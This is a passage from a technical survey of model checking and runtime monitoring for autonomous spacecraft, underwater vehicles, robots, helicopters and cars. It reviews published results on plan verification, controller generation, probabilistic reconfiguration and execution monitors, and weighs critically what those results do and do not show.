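| One instrument, 3 days | 0.20 s | 0.21 s |
| One instrument, 10 days | 0.39 s | 0.38 s |
| Two instruments, 3 days | 0.90 s | 3.00 s |
| Two instruments, 10 days | 5.93 s | 8.24 s |

Building the model took less than 0.2 seconds. Checking two more rules, one on the spacing of maintenance and one on doing science at every pericentre, added little time.

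Adding the second instrument made the hardest ten-day check about 22 times slower, a much larger effect than that of uncertainty about durations. With two instruments, the model checker also had to consider how their activities might overlap. Mars Express has seven instruments, so these results are weak evidence of how long a check of its full schedule would take. Ten days is longer than the mission's weekly plans, but much shorter than the three-month plans that MrSPOCK outlines. Cesta and colleagues call the times acceptable "for static analysis", meaning checks made before execution.

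### From a check to a controller

A winning strategy specifies what the executive should do in every situation the plan allows, so the model checker's output can serve as a controller for the plan. In *Generating Controllers for Flexible Plan Execution*, Orlandini, Finzi and colleagues contrast this with the usual method, in which the executive recalculates the remaining time limits after each event. A controller with all its decisions made in advance can react faster, but generating it takes extra time before execution. They warn that this delay may be too long for a machine that has to plan and act in quick succession.

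In *Using Validation and Verification Techniques for Robust Plan Execution*, Orlandini, Finzi and Cesta measured that extra time for a planetary rover in an example from an ESA robotics project. The rover had to drive to given places, take pictures and send them to an orbiter during communication windows. Its camera mount had to be in a safe position whenever the rover moved. They varied the number of pictures from one to five, the number of communication windows from one to four, and the uncertainty in each activity's duration from 0 to 20 seconds. The plans covered 150 to 550 seconds.

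Verification was often harder for plans that the planner found easily. With one or two communication windows, the planner needed only seconds, but its plans were loosely constrained and left the model checker many possible executions to examine. With three or four windows, planning took longer and produced tighter plans, which the model checker handled quickly. The planner ran out of memory on three of the hardest problems. When a system must finish both steps by a deadline, a quick planning run therefore does not guarantee enough time for the check.

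Orlandini and colleagues conclude that the overhead is acceptable for a fast planner that plans only a few minutes ahead. Their results only partly support this. They compare the time needed to generate a controller with the plan's duration, but leave out the hardest cases, which are all problems with five pictures and those with three or four pictures and fewer than three windows. These make up 8 of the 20 combinations of pictures and windows. The scale on their chart of generation times, which includes controllers optimised for speed, goes up to 3,000 seconds, while the longest plan lasted 550 seconds.

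Even in the remaining cases, generating a controller may take much of the time the plan covers. The rover would have to prepare the next controller while executing the current one, or wait somewhere safe. The tests also ran on a laptop with a 2.5 GHz processor, over a hundred times the clock speed of Deep Space 1's computer. The tests are good evidence for generating controllers for small problems on the ground, but weaker evidence for doing so on board.

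The researchers also used UPPAAL-TIGA to generate controllers that finish the plan as soon as possible, and ran both kinds in simulation. They considered the time saved negligible compared with the extra time needed to generate the optimised controllers. That is true of most longer plans. With five pictures, one window and no uncertainty, for example, the average duration fell only from 535 to 512 seconds. But with one picture and four windows, it fell from 116 to 66 seconds, so optimisation could be worthwhile for very short plans.

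### In the office and in operation

Some of these checks are for engineers who are still building the planner. For instance, they can use a model checker to test whether the domain model guarantees that communication eventually follows every science session. The test that exposed MrSPOCK's bug also helped with development, because it led the group to correct the optimiser.

The checks on individual plans could also run during normal operation. Cesta and colleagues wanted mission staff to have an independent checker for each plan before execution, and Orlandini and colleagues had in mind a control centre that prepares and tests plans before sending them to a spacecraft. A check that takes a few seconds would fit easily into Mars Express's two-day cycle, leaving staff time to correct a plan that failed. The controllers are meant for use during execution. Lanzilli, Cesta and colleagues (2019)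 were still using UPPAAL-TIGA both to check flexible plans and to generate strategies for executing them.

The guarantee holds only while every duration stays within the range the model allows. If that range is 120 to 130 seconds for a warm-up, the strategy has no rule for one still running after 131 seconds, and detecting the overrun requires a run-time monitor.

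## Underwater vehicles: model checking on board to filter and choose plans

If a Mars Express plan fails a check, mission staff can correct it. An underwater vehicle on a long mission can rarely contact its operators, so it has to handle such failures itself. *GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2019) describes a planning system for such vehicles that runs a model checker on board. The system is designed for the REMUS-100, a torpedo-shaped vehicle that surveys the sea in parallel lines and records the positions of objects it finds.

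### GRAVITAS: the model checker as planner

GRAVITAS normally plans with a model checker, PAT (Process Analysis Toolkit), rather than a separate planner. Engineers model the vehicle's tasks in PAT's language. GRAVITAS then uses PAT to check whether the model can reach a state in which the vehicle has visited every required location and is at its recovery point. If it can, PAT returns a sequence of actions that leads there, which GRAVITAS uses as the plan.

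PAT can also search for the sequence with the highest score. Surveying a location raises the score, and using energy lowers it. Returning to the recovery point earns more than all the surveys together, so a vehicle that is short of energy should skip surveys rather than fail to return.

GRAVITAS can use the same search to find conflicts between goals. In one example, the vehicle must surface to report by satellite but also avoid a hostile ship nearby. PAT finds no plan that does both until the model includes an action for moving away from the ship.

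Bride and colleagues also used PAT to prove that, in every execution of their example model, the vehicle never runs into an obstacle, never runs out of battery during the mission and never surfaces within 3 units of a hostile vessel. Every plan that PAT derives from this model therefore has these three safety properties.

The value of this check depends on how detailed the model is. In the published model, the action "go to" moves the vehicle from one listed location to the next in a single step, so the check covers the locations but not the water between them. A separate program turns the list of locations into a smooth path, and Bride and colleagues leave verifying that path to future work.

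The published model also shows why separate safety properties are useful. "Go to" requires the remaining energy to be at least equal to the distance, but the trip uses the distance multiplied by the energy needed per metre. If the vehicle has 100 units left and uses 2 per metre, the model would allow a 90-metre trip that needs 180 units. A check that energy never falls below zero would expose this mistake.

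The researchers measured planning times on the type of chip that a customised REMUS-100 carries. In the simpler version of the task, PAT chose only the order of the survey areas. In the detailed version, it also chose where to enter and leave each area.

| Survey areas | Order only | Order, entry and exit points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 s | 0.14 s |
| 3 | 0.01 s | 3.20 s |
| 4 | 0.03 s | 40.26 s |
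| 5 | 0.16 s | 290.70 s |

They conclude that the detailed version is practical only for fewer than three areas. This seems cautious, since the vehicle travels at 1.5 metres per second and would cover less than 5 metres while planning for three. With five, however, it would travel over 400 metres before it had a plan.

They then tested GRAVITAS in a simulated mission with three areas and 60,000 units of energy. A strong current, which doubled energy use, could start at random. The first survey used 23,284 units instead of the expected 14,400, so GRAVITAS raised its estimates of future consumption by 62% and planned again. PAT found that the vehicle could no longer survey everything and chose the more rewarding of the two remaining areas. The current then eased, and the vehicle reached its recovery point. Each round of planning took about a second. Bride and colleagues had not yet tried the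 system at sea.

### Using a planner that nobody trusts

Aircraft and land vehicles may need plans faster than PAT can produce them. For these, Bride and colleagues propose using a heuristic planner and treating it as untrusted:

1. The heuristic planner proposes a plan.
2. PAT simulates the plan on the verified model, much as VAL does on a PDDL task. This is much faster than model checking.
3. If the simulation succeeds, the vehicle uses the plan.
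4. If it fails, the system adds the plan to a list of forbidden plans, and the planner tries again.

They report no test of this procedure, but argue that an accepted plan has the same formal guarantee as one from PAT. For a safety property, PAT has already proved that no execution of the model violates it. The simulation shows that the plan is an execution of the model, so the plan cannot violate the property, however the heuristic planner found it. The simulation also has to test whether the plan reaches the goal.

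The argument depends on the simulation using the model that PAT verified, but GRAVITAS changes its model during the mission. Once the estimate of energy use rises to 162%, a proof about the battery that relied on the old estimate no longer applies. Verifying the whole model again could take the time that the heuristic planner was meant to save. It would be faster to test the safety properties in each state that the simulation visits, as in the warehouse robot's airlock check. If every action has one outcome, this gives the same guarantee for the plan without an earlier proof about the model.

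Actions with several outcomes are harder. Suppose the vehicle has 100 units of energy and plans to survey area A, survey area B and return. Each survey uses 30 units, or 60 in a strong current, and the return trip uses 20. The model forbids any action that needs more energy than the vehicle has left.

| Strong current | Energy needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80 | The vehicle returns |
| During one survey | 110 | It finishes both surveys but cannot return |
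| During both surveys | 140 | It cannot finish the second survey |

This plan passes a simulation that assumes calm water. The property "energy never falls below zero" holds in every case, because the model blocks any action that would violate it. The safety guarantee therefore holds if the model includes every possible outcome, but the vehicle may still be stranded.

PAT's own plans have the same weakness. PAT searches for only one execution that reaches the goal, so it can choose calm water just as it chooses the order of the surveys. Bride and colleagues are therefore right that the two guarantees are equal, but neither ensures that the vehicle will return. GRAVITAS handles surprises by replanning, which helps only while the vehicle has enough energy to get back. A stronger check would follow every outcome, or look for a strategy that works in all of them, as UPPAAL-TIGA does for flexible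 plans.

### The cost of rejected plans

Forbidding plans one at a time could take a very long time. With five survey areas and four combinations of entry and exit points for each, there are 5! × 4^5 = 122,880 plans that visit every area once. If the vehicle lacks the energy to survey five areas, all these plans fail, and the heuristic planner might propose every one before it proposes a plan that visits only four.

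The system could rule out more plans after each failure by recording where the simulation stopped. If every action has one outcome, any other plan that begins with the same steps will fail at the same point, so the planner can exclude all of them at once. CIRCA uses its error traces similarly, to find the decisions responsible for a failure. The system would also have to review its list whenever the model changes, because a plan that uses too much energy in a strong current may work in calm water. And it would need a time limit and a fallback, such as going straight to the recovery point.

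Accepted plans may also be worse than PAT's, because the simulation only tests whether a plan is allowed. In the simulated mission, the area that PAT chose after the first survey was worth 31,313 points and the other 22,807. A plan for the other area would have passed the check if the vehicle had enough energy for it. Bride and colleagues acknowledge that the plans may not be optimal, but do not measure how far they fall short.

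### Choosing a plan by its chance of success

Requiring a plan to work in every possible outcome can be too strict, since almost any plan fails if enough things go wrong. Probabilistic model checking instead computes how likely a plan is to meet its requirements. A common model is a Markov chain, which consists of states and the probabilities of moving between them, where each probability depends only on the current state. When the check runs during a mission, the vehicle can update these probabilities from its latest sensor data.

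For example, suppose a vehicle has two plans for surveying a strip of seabed and needs a chance of success of at least 90%. Plan A uses a wide sonar. Each pass produces a good image with probability 0.7, and with probability *f* a fault ends the survey. Otherwise the image is blurred and the vehicle repeats the pass. If *x* is the probability that the vehicle eventually gets a good image, then

*x* = 0.7 + (0.3 − *f*)*x*, so *x* = 0.7 / (0.7 + *f*).

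Plan B uses a narrow sonar, which needs two passes. Each pass succeeds with probability 0.95 and cannot be repeated, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.95² = 0.9025.

| Fault rate *f* of the wide sonar | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.2% | 90.25% |
| 0.10 | 87.5% | 90.25% |

At first, plan A is better. If the fault rate rises to 0.10, plan A no longer meets the requirement and the vehicle should choose plan B. The two plans are equally good at a fault rate of about 0.076.

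The calculation is exact, but the fault rate it uses is an estimate. One fault in ten passes gives an estimate of 0.10, but a sonar with a true rate of 0.02 has an 18% chance of at least one fault in ten passes. A vehicle that relies on so few observations may switch to the worse plan.

### Adapting to failing sensors

Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks (2014), in *Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification using Caching, Lookahead, and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration*, applied run-time probabilistic model checking to a simulated underwater vehicle, using the model checker PRISM. The vehicle had three, four or six sensors that measured the same property of the water, such as its salinity. Sensors could slow down or fail, and measurements were less accurate when the vehicle moved faster. For every 10 metres, the sensors had to take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements and use at most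 120 joules of energy.

Here PRISM checked configurations rather than sequences of actions. Each configuration was a speed and a choice of which sensors to switch on. Every five seconds, the vehicle updated its model with the latest measurement rates and used PRISM to evaluate the possible configurations. It then discarded those that broke a requirement and used the best one left.

In *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems*, Gerasimou (2016) describes a mission with three sensors. When one slowed down, the vehicle switched it off and started another. When that one also slowed down, the vehicle continued with the remaining sensor and reduced its own speed considerably to collect enough measurements. It sometimes detected a sensor's recovery late because it tested inactive sensors only from time to time.

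The model has five states per sensor, so with six sensors it has 5^6 = 15,625. PRISM can handle far larger models, but it has to repeat the analysis for many configurations. The researchers tried three ways to reduce this work:

- Caching stores recent results and reuses them when the same values recur.
- Lookahead uses idle time between checks to analyse situations close to the present one, in case they occur next.
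- Near-optimal search stops at the first configuration that meets the requirements and scores close to the best seen so far. If scores have ranged from 1.5 to 5.5, for example, it accepts any valid configuration that scores at least 5.1.

Gerasimou tested them in simulations of 2,000 checks each. When measurement rates varied by up to 2% in normal operation, all three methods cut the number of analyses to between 5.2% and 7.6% of the number without them. Decision time fell to less than 17.5% of the time without them, except during the near-optimal search's initial learning period. When rates varied by up to 10%, cache size became important. The table shows the number of analyses as a share of the number without these methods.

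| Results the cache can hold | Caching | Caching and lookahead | Caching and near-optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 58.6% | 58.6% | 19–23% |
| 100,000 | 34.4% | 30.1% | 19–23% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.4% | 17.6% | 19–23% |

These figures leave out the extra analyses that lookahead runs in idle time. Lookahead shortens the wait for a decision, but those analyses can increase the total work, a disadvantage for a vehicle with limited power. Near-optimal search reduces both the wait and the work. Its configurations met the requirements, but their cost function values were on average 28.3% higher than those of the best configurations with three sensors and 34.2% higher with six. The simulations ran on a desktop computer with a 3.4 GHz processor, so they are better evidence of the relative savings than of the speed on a vehicle.

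Caching can weaken the guarantee if the system rounds sensor readings before looking up a result. Coarse rounding makes a match more likely, but the stored result may have been computed for slightly different conditions. The system could then accept a configuration that narrowly fails a requirement.

### Other ways to avoid repeating a check

Often only a small part of a model changes between checks. In such cases, *On Incremental Quantitative Verification for Probabilistic Systems* by Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues argues for reusing earlier results. One method that Gerasimou reviews divides the model into groups within which every state can reach every other. When probabilities change, it analyses only the groups that the change affects, directly or indirectly.

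Another method checks the components of a system separately. The analysis of one component assumes something about another, such as that it delivers its data with probability at least 0.99, and a second analysis confirms the assumption. This avoids building the combined model, which can be enormous. Gerasimou cites a simple cloud service with eight server, application and database instances whose combined model had 1.76 × 10^14 states. But finding suitable assumptions takes expertise, and the components may influence one another in complicated ways. Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*, note that many systems require joint analysis of several interdependent probabilistic models.

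In parametric model checking, a program derives a formula such as 0.7 / (0.7 + *f*) before the mission, and the vehicle then only has to insert its latest estimate of *f*. In experiments that Gerasimou cites, this was several orders of magnitude faster than a new analysis. However, the formula can become very long for large models, and it becomes useless if the model's structure changes.

### LISA: ranking the options

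LISA, the Limited Instruction Set Agent, is a control program for autonomous vehicles developed at the University of Sheffield. It has a library of plans that engineers write in advance. Each plan has a trigger, such as "block explored", and conditions under which it applies. If several plans apply, LISA needs a way to choose between them.

In *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016) propose that a planner suggest several options and that PRISM find the one most likely to succeed. In their example, a surface vessel explores two areas and uses twice as much fuel in bad weather. When it has to choose between exploring the next block and moving to the other area, PRISM computes the chance of completing the mission after each choice, and the vessel takes the option with the higher chance.

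Izzo, Qu and Veres automated the modelling in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2018), with a program that translates the agent's code into a PRISM model in tens of milliseconds. If no two plans have the same trigger and conditions, LISA never has to choose between plans, and the model is a Markov chain. Otherwise, the model is a Markov decision process, which contains choices as well as probabilities. PRISM can then compute the lowest and highest chance of success over all possible choices.

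They tested both kinds of model on a mine-hunting surface vessel with ten plans, using a laptop:

| | Markov chain | Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| States | 157,072 | 270,268 |
| Time to build the model | 38.1 s | 38.1 s |
| Time to answer one question | 2.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Lowest chance of completing the mission within 100 steps | 63.9% | 63.6% |

Building the model took most of the time, and Izzo and colleagues suggest doing this before the mission. During the mission, PRISM would then only have to run queries about the vessel's current state, each taking about two seconds. If the probabilities change, as in the sonar example, PRISM would have to rebuild the model unless a parametric formula is available.

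The measurements suggest that a slow vessel could use PRISM to choose between plans, but Izzo and colleagues report no mission in which one did. The highest-ranked plan may also not be good enough. For example, it may have a 64% chance of success when the requirement is 90%.

### A small robot that plans within milliseconds

Two seconds is too long for a robot that is about to hit a wall, so *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) sets a deadline of 100 milliseconds. An earlier project used the model checker Spin to plan overtaking manoeuvres for a simulated car. Verification took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and exchanging data with the simulator added about three seconds. Chandler and colleagues avoided this delay by writing a small model checker as part of the robot's code.

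Their wheeled robot has a Raspberry Pi 3, an inexpensive computer with a 1.2 GHz processor and 1 GB of memory. A laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding objects about five times per second. When the robot detects an obstacle ahead, it uses the latest scan to fill in a model with 15 states. It then looks for a plan of two to four steps, trying the shortest first:

- Two steps: turn 90 degrees left or right, then drive on.
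- Three steps: turn 90 degrees twice in the same direction, then drive back. The robot does this if there are obstacles close by on both sides.
- Four steps: turn, drive a short distance, turn again, then drive on.

The model checker tests the formula ¬(*safe* U (*safe* ∧ *horizon*)), where U means "until" and *horizon* is true if the robot can see no obstacle in its future direction of travel. The formula means that no path through safe states leads to a safe state with a clear view ahead. A counterexample is such a path, and the robot uses it as its plan.

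Chandler and colleagues compared this robot with one that reacted to a single obstacle at a time. They ran each method 45 times in a cul-de-sac. The model-checking robot generally took shorter paths out and had no collisions, while the reactive robot had three.

They then let each robot drive around a closed area for two five-minute runs. The reactive robot had six collisions and spent 89 seconds of one run and 79 seconds of the other in a cul-de-sac it had already left once. The model-checking robot had no collisions and turned away from the cul-de-sac each time it approached, although it once needed three plans in a row to do so. Its planning times in these runs were well below the deadline:

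| Steps in the plan | Number of plans | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 6.6 ms | 14.1 ms |
| 3 | 32 | 7.6 ms | 12.2 ms |
| 4 | 18 | 11.5 ms | 21.6 ms |

The results are good evidence that planning a few steps ahead helps and that a cheap computer can do it in time. They are weaker evidence for model checking itself, because the reactive robot used for comparison could not plan ahead. An ordinary search through the same 15 states might have done as well.

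The model checker in this robot replaces the planner, and no other program checks its plans. Before the search, the robot's code uses the laser scan to decide which future positions have enough free space around them. A mistake at this stage can lead to a plan that is safe in the model but not in the room. On a second robot with a different scanner, one of nine runs went wrong because the scanner reported points where there was no obstacle, and the robot tried to avoid them.

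Chandler and colleagues give an informal proof that no obstacle can enter a safety zone around the robot while it drives straight. The proof requires the robot to watch a strip ahead that is as wide as this zone. In the experiments, they used a narrower strip to let the robot fit through tight gaps, so an obstacle could have entered the zone unnoticed. The proof also assumes that only the robot moves, so it does not cover a person who steps into its path.

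## Unmanned helicopters: monitoring whether a plan's assumptions still hold

Every check made before execution rests on assumptions about the world, as the safety proof for the wheeled robot does. A plan can pass a correct check and still fail because an action does not have its usual effect, or because something else changes the world. To detect either problem, the machine has to compare the world with the plan's assumptions while it carries out the plan.

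*A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems* (Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz, 2009) describes a system that monitors whether a plan's assumptions still hold while an unmanned helicopter carries it out. The helicopters, at Linköping University in Sweden, are 3.6 metres long and weigh up to 95 kg at take-off. The team had in mind disasters like the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, where helicopters could search for injured people and bring them food, water and medicine. Each helicopter would pick up boxes with an electromagnet on a winch, or load several boxes onto a carrier and lift the carrier.

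A program called TALplanner plans the deliveries. It builds a plan from the first action onwards and uses rules from its designers to discard poor partial plans, such as those that move a box already at its destination. A plan for one helicopter, one carrier and four boxes has about 150 to 250 actions, and TALplanner typically finds one in less than a second. The planner assumes that every action succeeds, but a helicopter may drop its box or fail to lift an overloaded carrier.

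The designers write monitor formulas in the same temporal logic that TALplanner uses, to state which conditions matter. One formula might require a box to stay attached during the flight, and another might require the helicopter to reach its flight altitude after take-off. Comparing each observed state with the one the planner predicted would reveal many harmless differences. For example, the helicopter should not abort its mission because a sensor measures an altitude of 4.984 metres when the plan predicts 5.

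### Rewriting a formula after each state

During the flight, other software combines the sensor readings into a new state at regular intervals. The monitor then applies formula progression, a method that Bacchus and Kabanza developed in the 1990s. It replaces each formula with a new one that describes what must hold from the next state onwards:

φ holds in [*s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ] if and only if Progress(φ, *s*₀) holds in [*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ].

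For simple facts *p* and *q*, and states *d* milliseconds apart, the main rules are:

- "*p*" becomes true or false, depending on the current state.
- "Always *p*" stays the same if *p* holds now, and otherwise becomes false.
- "*p* within *t* milliseconds" becomes true if *p* holds now. Otherwise it becomes "*p* within *t* − *d* milliseconds", or false if no time is left.
- "*p* until *q*" becomes true if *q* holds now. It stays the same if only *p* holds, and becomes false if neither does.

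Suppose the sensor on the magnet sometimes loses contact for a moment. The designers could use the formula "always (attached within 200 milliseconds)", so that a brief gap does not count as a dropped box. With a new state every 100 milliseconds, the monitor might proceed as follows:

| Time | Sensor reading | What must hold from the next state onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Attached | The original formula |
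| 100 ms | Not attached | The original formula, and "attached within 100 ms" |
| 200 ms | Not attached | The original formula, and "attached in the next state" |
| 300 ms | Not attached | False, so the monitor reports a violation |

The reading at 200 milliseconds creates a second deadline, but the monitor can drop it because the first one is stricter. If the last reading had been "attached", only the original formula would have remained. The monitor never has to store earlier states, because the rewritten formula contains all the information from them that the monitor still needs.

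### Tying formulas to actions

A box has to stay attached only while a helicopter is carrying it. Doherty and colleagues first consider a formula that requires the box to stay attached once a helicopter carrying it is at 7 metres or higher, until the helicopter descends to 4 metres. This formula does not cover a box that falls before the helicopter reaches 7 metres. The requirement also ends if the helicopter briefly dips below 4 metres on the way.

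They solve this by attaching formulas to types of action. When TALplanner adds "attach box" to a plan, it fills in the particular helicopter and box, and the monitor starts checking the formula when that action begins. Formulas can also refer to execution flags, which are facts about which action is currently running. The formula for "attach box" is:

*executing-attach-box* U[0,5000] (*attached* U *executing-detach-box*)

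Here U means "until". The box must become attached within 5,000 milliseconds, while the action is still running, and then stay attached until the helicopter starts to detach it.

The system can derive many formulas from the domain model, such as ones that require an action's preconditions to hold when the action starts and its effects to hold when it ends. With only these two checks, the system might not detect a box lost in flight until minutes later, when the helicopter tried to put it down. So the system also looks for causal links in the finished plan. It finds that "attach box" makes a fact true, that "detach box" needs this fact, and that no action in between changes it. From this it generates the same formula as above, but without the limit of 5,000 milliseconds.

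The designers choose which of these conditions to monitor, since violating some is harmless and checking others requires sensors that are expensive or interrupt the mission. The derived formulas also depend on the model, so if the model omits that an action briefly puts the box down, the monitor will raise a false alarm.

### From an alarm to a new plan

When a formula becomes false, the helicopter cancels its plan, brakes if necessary and hovers. It may then carry out a recovery action linked to that formula. For instance, after a failed take-off with a carrier, this action can lower the estimate of how many boxes the helicopter can lift. TALplanner then makes a new plan from the current state. If the same failure keeps happening, the recovery action can drop a goal or ask a human for help. Hovering gives TALplanner time to replan, but a car in fast traffic may not have time to wait for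 a new plan.

The monitoring takes little computing power. In *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System*, Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008) tested two typical formulas on a helicopter's onboard 1.4 GHz computer, with a new state arriving every 100 milliseconds. The 2009 article gives the time per formula.

| Formula | Time per state | Number the computer could handle in the worst case |
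|---|---|---|
| *p* is never false for more than a second | 30–47 µs | About 2,500 |
| If *p* is false, a full second of *p* must begin within a second | 32–72 µs | About 1,500 |

The missions used at most a few dozen formulas at a time. Checking thirty formulas at 72 microseconds each would take about 2.2 milliseconds of every 100. Checking a time limit of an hour takes no more computation than checking a limit of a second. These figures exclude collecting and processing sensor data, which Doherty and colleagues consider the more likely bottleneck.

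The evidence that the monitor catches failures comes mostly from simulation. The winch and magnet were still under development, so the team could use the real helicopters to test only formulas about flight, and these helicopters rarely malfunctioned. They simulated the deliveries using the real flight control software and deliberately caused failures such as dropped boxes. Other failures happened by accident, such as when a released box bounced and rolled away. The monitor detected various kinds of failure, but the researchers do not report how many it missed or how often it raised a false alarm. The simulator also supplied the position of every dropped box, whereas a real helicopter would have to find the box before TALplanner could plan again.

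### RVPLAN: monitors generated from a planning model

The Linköping designers still had to write or select the formulas. *RVPLAN* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022) describes a tool that automatically generates monitors from a planning model in PDDL, the language used in planning competitions. In the paper's example, a rover has to inspect two tanks of radioactive material on a grid of nine cells. The plan is to move right, inspect the first tank, move down twice and inspect the second tank. The rover may enter a cell only if it is empty and free of high radiation, but radiation can spread after the planner has finished.

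The monitor receives a report of each action and each new observation. For every action, it checks a formula about the past, which requires that whenever the action occurs, each of its preconditions has been observed to hold and no later observation has contradicted it. If the rover has detected radiation in the next cell since the planner ran, the move into that cell violates the formula. The rover has to report the move before making it, or the violation will be found too late to prevent it.

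RVPLAN can generate these formulas in two ways. The instantiated method produces one formula for each action in a particular plan, so a new plan needs a new monitor. The parameterised method produces one formula for each type of action, covering all possible robots, cells and tanks, so the monitor can be reused until the action descriptions change.

Ferrando and Cardoso found that both methods generated their formulas in less than a tenth of a second. The instantiated method was faster at turning the formulas into a monitor for plans of up to about 70 actions, but the parameterised method was faster for longer plans because its time did not depend on the plan's length. The time to check an execution grew in proportion to the number of events, and grew faster with the instantiated method. Ferrando and Cardoso suggest starting with an instantiated monitor and switching to the parameterised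 one when it is ready. They leave realistic case studies to future work, so the measurements give little indication of the overhead on a working robot.

The 2022 tool only reports violations. An earlier workshop version, *RVPLAN* (2021), also used violations to correct the planner's model of the environment and trigger replanning. Correcting facts about the environment is not enough if an actuator is broken, because the planner may choose the same action again. Ferrando and Cardoso (2025) address this in *Runtime Monitoring of Action Specifications for Replanning in Classical Planning* by using monitors to update the action descriptions before replanning.

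The world can also turn out better than the planner assumed. In *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, Borrajo and Veloso (2024) have the planner record changes that would make a better plan possible, so the robot can watch for them.

### Alarms that come too late

A monitor can raise the alarm later than necessary. In *Planning and acting in the real world*, Lascarides distinguishes action monitoring, which checks whether the next action is feasible, from plan monitoring, which checks the rest of the plan. RVPLAN does only action monitoring. If radiation reaches the last cell on the route while the rover is at its starting point, the monitor reports nothing until the rover is about to enter that cell. By then a better route may no longer be available. If no sensor has measured the cell since the planner ran, the monitor accepts the old observation and raises no alarm.

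Monitoring causal links, as at Linköping, gives earlier warnings, but only for facts that a previous action made true. A formula with a deadline may also stay undecided until the deadline passes.

A monitor can sometimes avoid this delay by predicting a violation. *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions* (Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated aeroplane patrolling three locations in an increasingly strong wind. The monitor repeatedly predicted the plane's path from its position, the wind and the autopilot's steering rules. On one leg it predicted that the plane would miss its target by over 100 metres, so the plane computed new paths until it found one that would reach the target. When the wind became too strong, the plane returned to its launch point in response to the monitor's prediction.

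The plane can also respond differently to different predictions. *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification* (Gorostiaga, Zudaire et al., 2022) specifies that it should try again after a near miss, skip a location it is about to miss completely, and land if it drifts too far off course. The predictions depend on a model of the plane that may be wrong, so the monitor keeps adjusting one of the model's parameters during the flight to reduce the error.

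### Noise and false alarms

False alarms can do more harm than a missed minor failure. If one keeps recurring, the helicopter may repeatedly cancel its plan and stop working. A formula such as "the speed is always at most *T*" is especially prone to false alarms, because a single bad reading violates it.

Doherty and colleagues suggest the formula "always (speed at most *T* within τ milliseconds)", which has the same form as the example with the magnet. This may be too lenient. With τ = 1,000 and a reading every 100 milliseconds, a helicopter could exceed the limit in ten of every eleven readings without violating the formula. A stricter version requires that, after any reading above the limit, the speed soon returns to within the limit and stays there for a whole interval. Readings can also arrive late or out of order. The monitor can wait for them before it evaluates a state, but this delays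 real alarms by the length of the wait.

Later work at Linköping builds uncertainty into the logic. The original progression method assumes that every state is fully known. *Approximate Stream Reasoning with Metric Temporal Logic Under Uncertainty* (de Leng and Heintz, 2019) extends it to follow all the states that fit the observations, and lets users trade some precision for speed. In slides by Tiger (2019), the requirement that a drone stay above 3 metres becomes a requirement that it be above 3 metres with at least 99% probability. The same test can apply to a predicted altitude.

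### Assumptions that nobody monitors

Some assumptions do not appear in the planning model, so no tool can use the model to derive monitors for them. Zudaire and colleagues give the example of a drone that photographs an area to search for a missing person. If it tilts while taking a picture, the photograph may leave out part of the area. The drone then completes its plan, and the searchers wrongly conclude that the person is not there. The researchers call this a silent mission failure.

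They wrote a separate monitor for this assumption. It checks that, while the camera takes a picture, the drone is within 1 metre of its target position, higher than 8 metres, and tilted less than about 3 degrees. They tested it on real flights with a small drone that had 116 locations to search. The monitor used less than 13.4 MB of memory and recorded violations so that searchers could find out after the flight which photographs to distrust.

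Engineers still have to think of each assumption and write it down correctly. As printed in 2021, the simplified formula only sets an upper limit on the tilt angle, so it would accept a steep tilt in the negative direction. The 2022 version by Gorostiaga and colleagues uses the angle's absolute value.

### Questions that one flight cannot settle

At any time, a monitor has observed only a finite part of an execution, which may not be enough to decide whether a formula is true. It can find "The speed is always below 50" false during a flight, but cannot confirm it while the flight continues. It can confirm "The helicopter eventually delivers the box" once the box is delivered, but cannot rule it out before then, because the helicopter might still deliver the box later. It can neither confirm nor rule out "The helicopter always eventually returns to base", because the helicopter might or might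 not return again, however many times it has already done so.

Deadlines solve part of this problem. If the helicopter has to deliver the box within an hour, the monitor will have a result within that hour. The formula for carrying a box requires the box to stay attached until the helicopter starts to detach it, so a helicopter that hovers indefinitely with its box never violates the formula. Adding a limit on flight time would let the monitor detect this failure. Mars Express similarly needs a monitor to detect activities that overrun their permitted duration. RVPLAN avoids the difficulty by checking only conditions about the past, so the result is available as soon as an action occurs.

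Even a definite answer applies only to the execution the monitor observed, so a delivery in calm air provides no evidence about the same plan in a strong wind.

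## Automated cars: proving a trajectory safe before driving it

A car in traffic may already be unable to avoid a collision by the time a monitor detects the danger. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents a method, developed at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), that checks each movement before the car makes it. The car's motion planner proposes a trajectory, which gives the car's position at each moment over the next few seconds. The method then determines whether the controller, which steers and brakes the car, may follow that trajectory. It works with any planner, including one based on machine learning, because it checks only the trajectory.

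Koschi (2021) explains in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* why road testing alone is not enough. Automated cars would have to drive about 8 billion kilometres to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. A thousand cars driving day and night at an average of 75 km/h would need over 12 years to cover that distance.

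### Predicting every legal move

The method uses reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system can reach from given starting states. CIRCA's verifier does this for states with clocks, while here the states are the positions and speeds of road users. For each road user, the program computes an occupancy set, which contains every place that person or vehicle could be at a given time.

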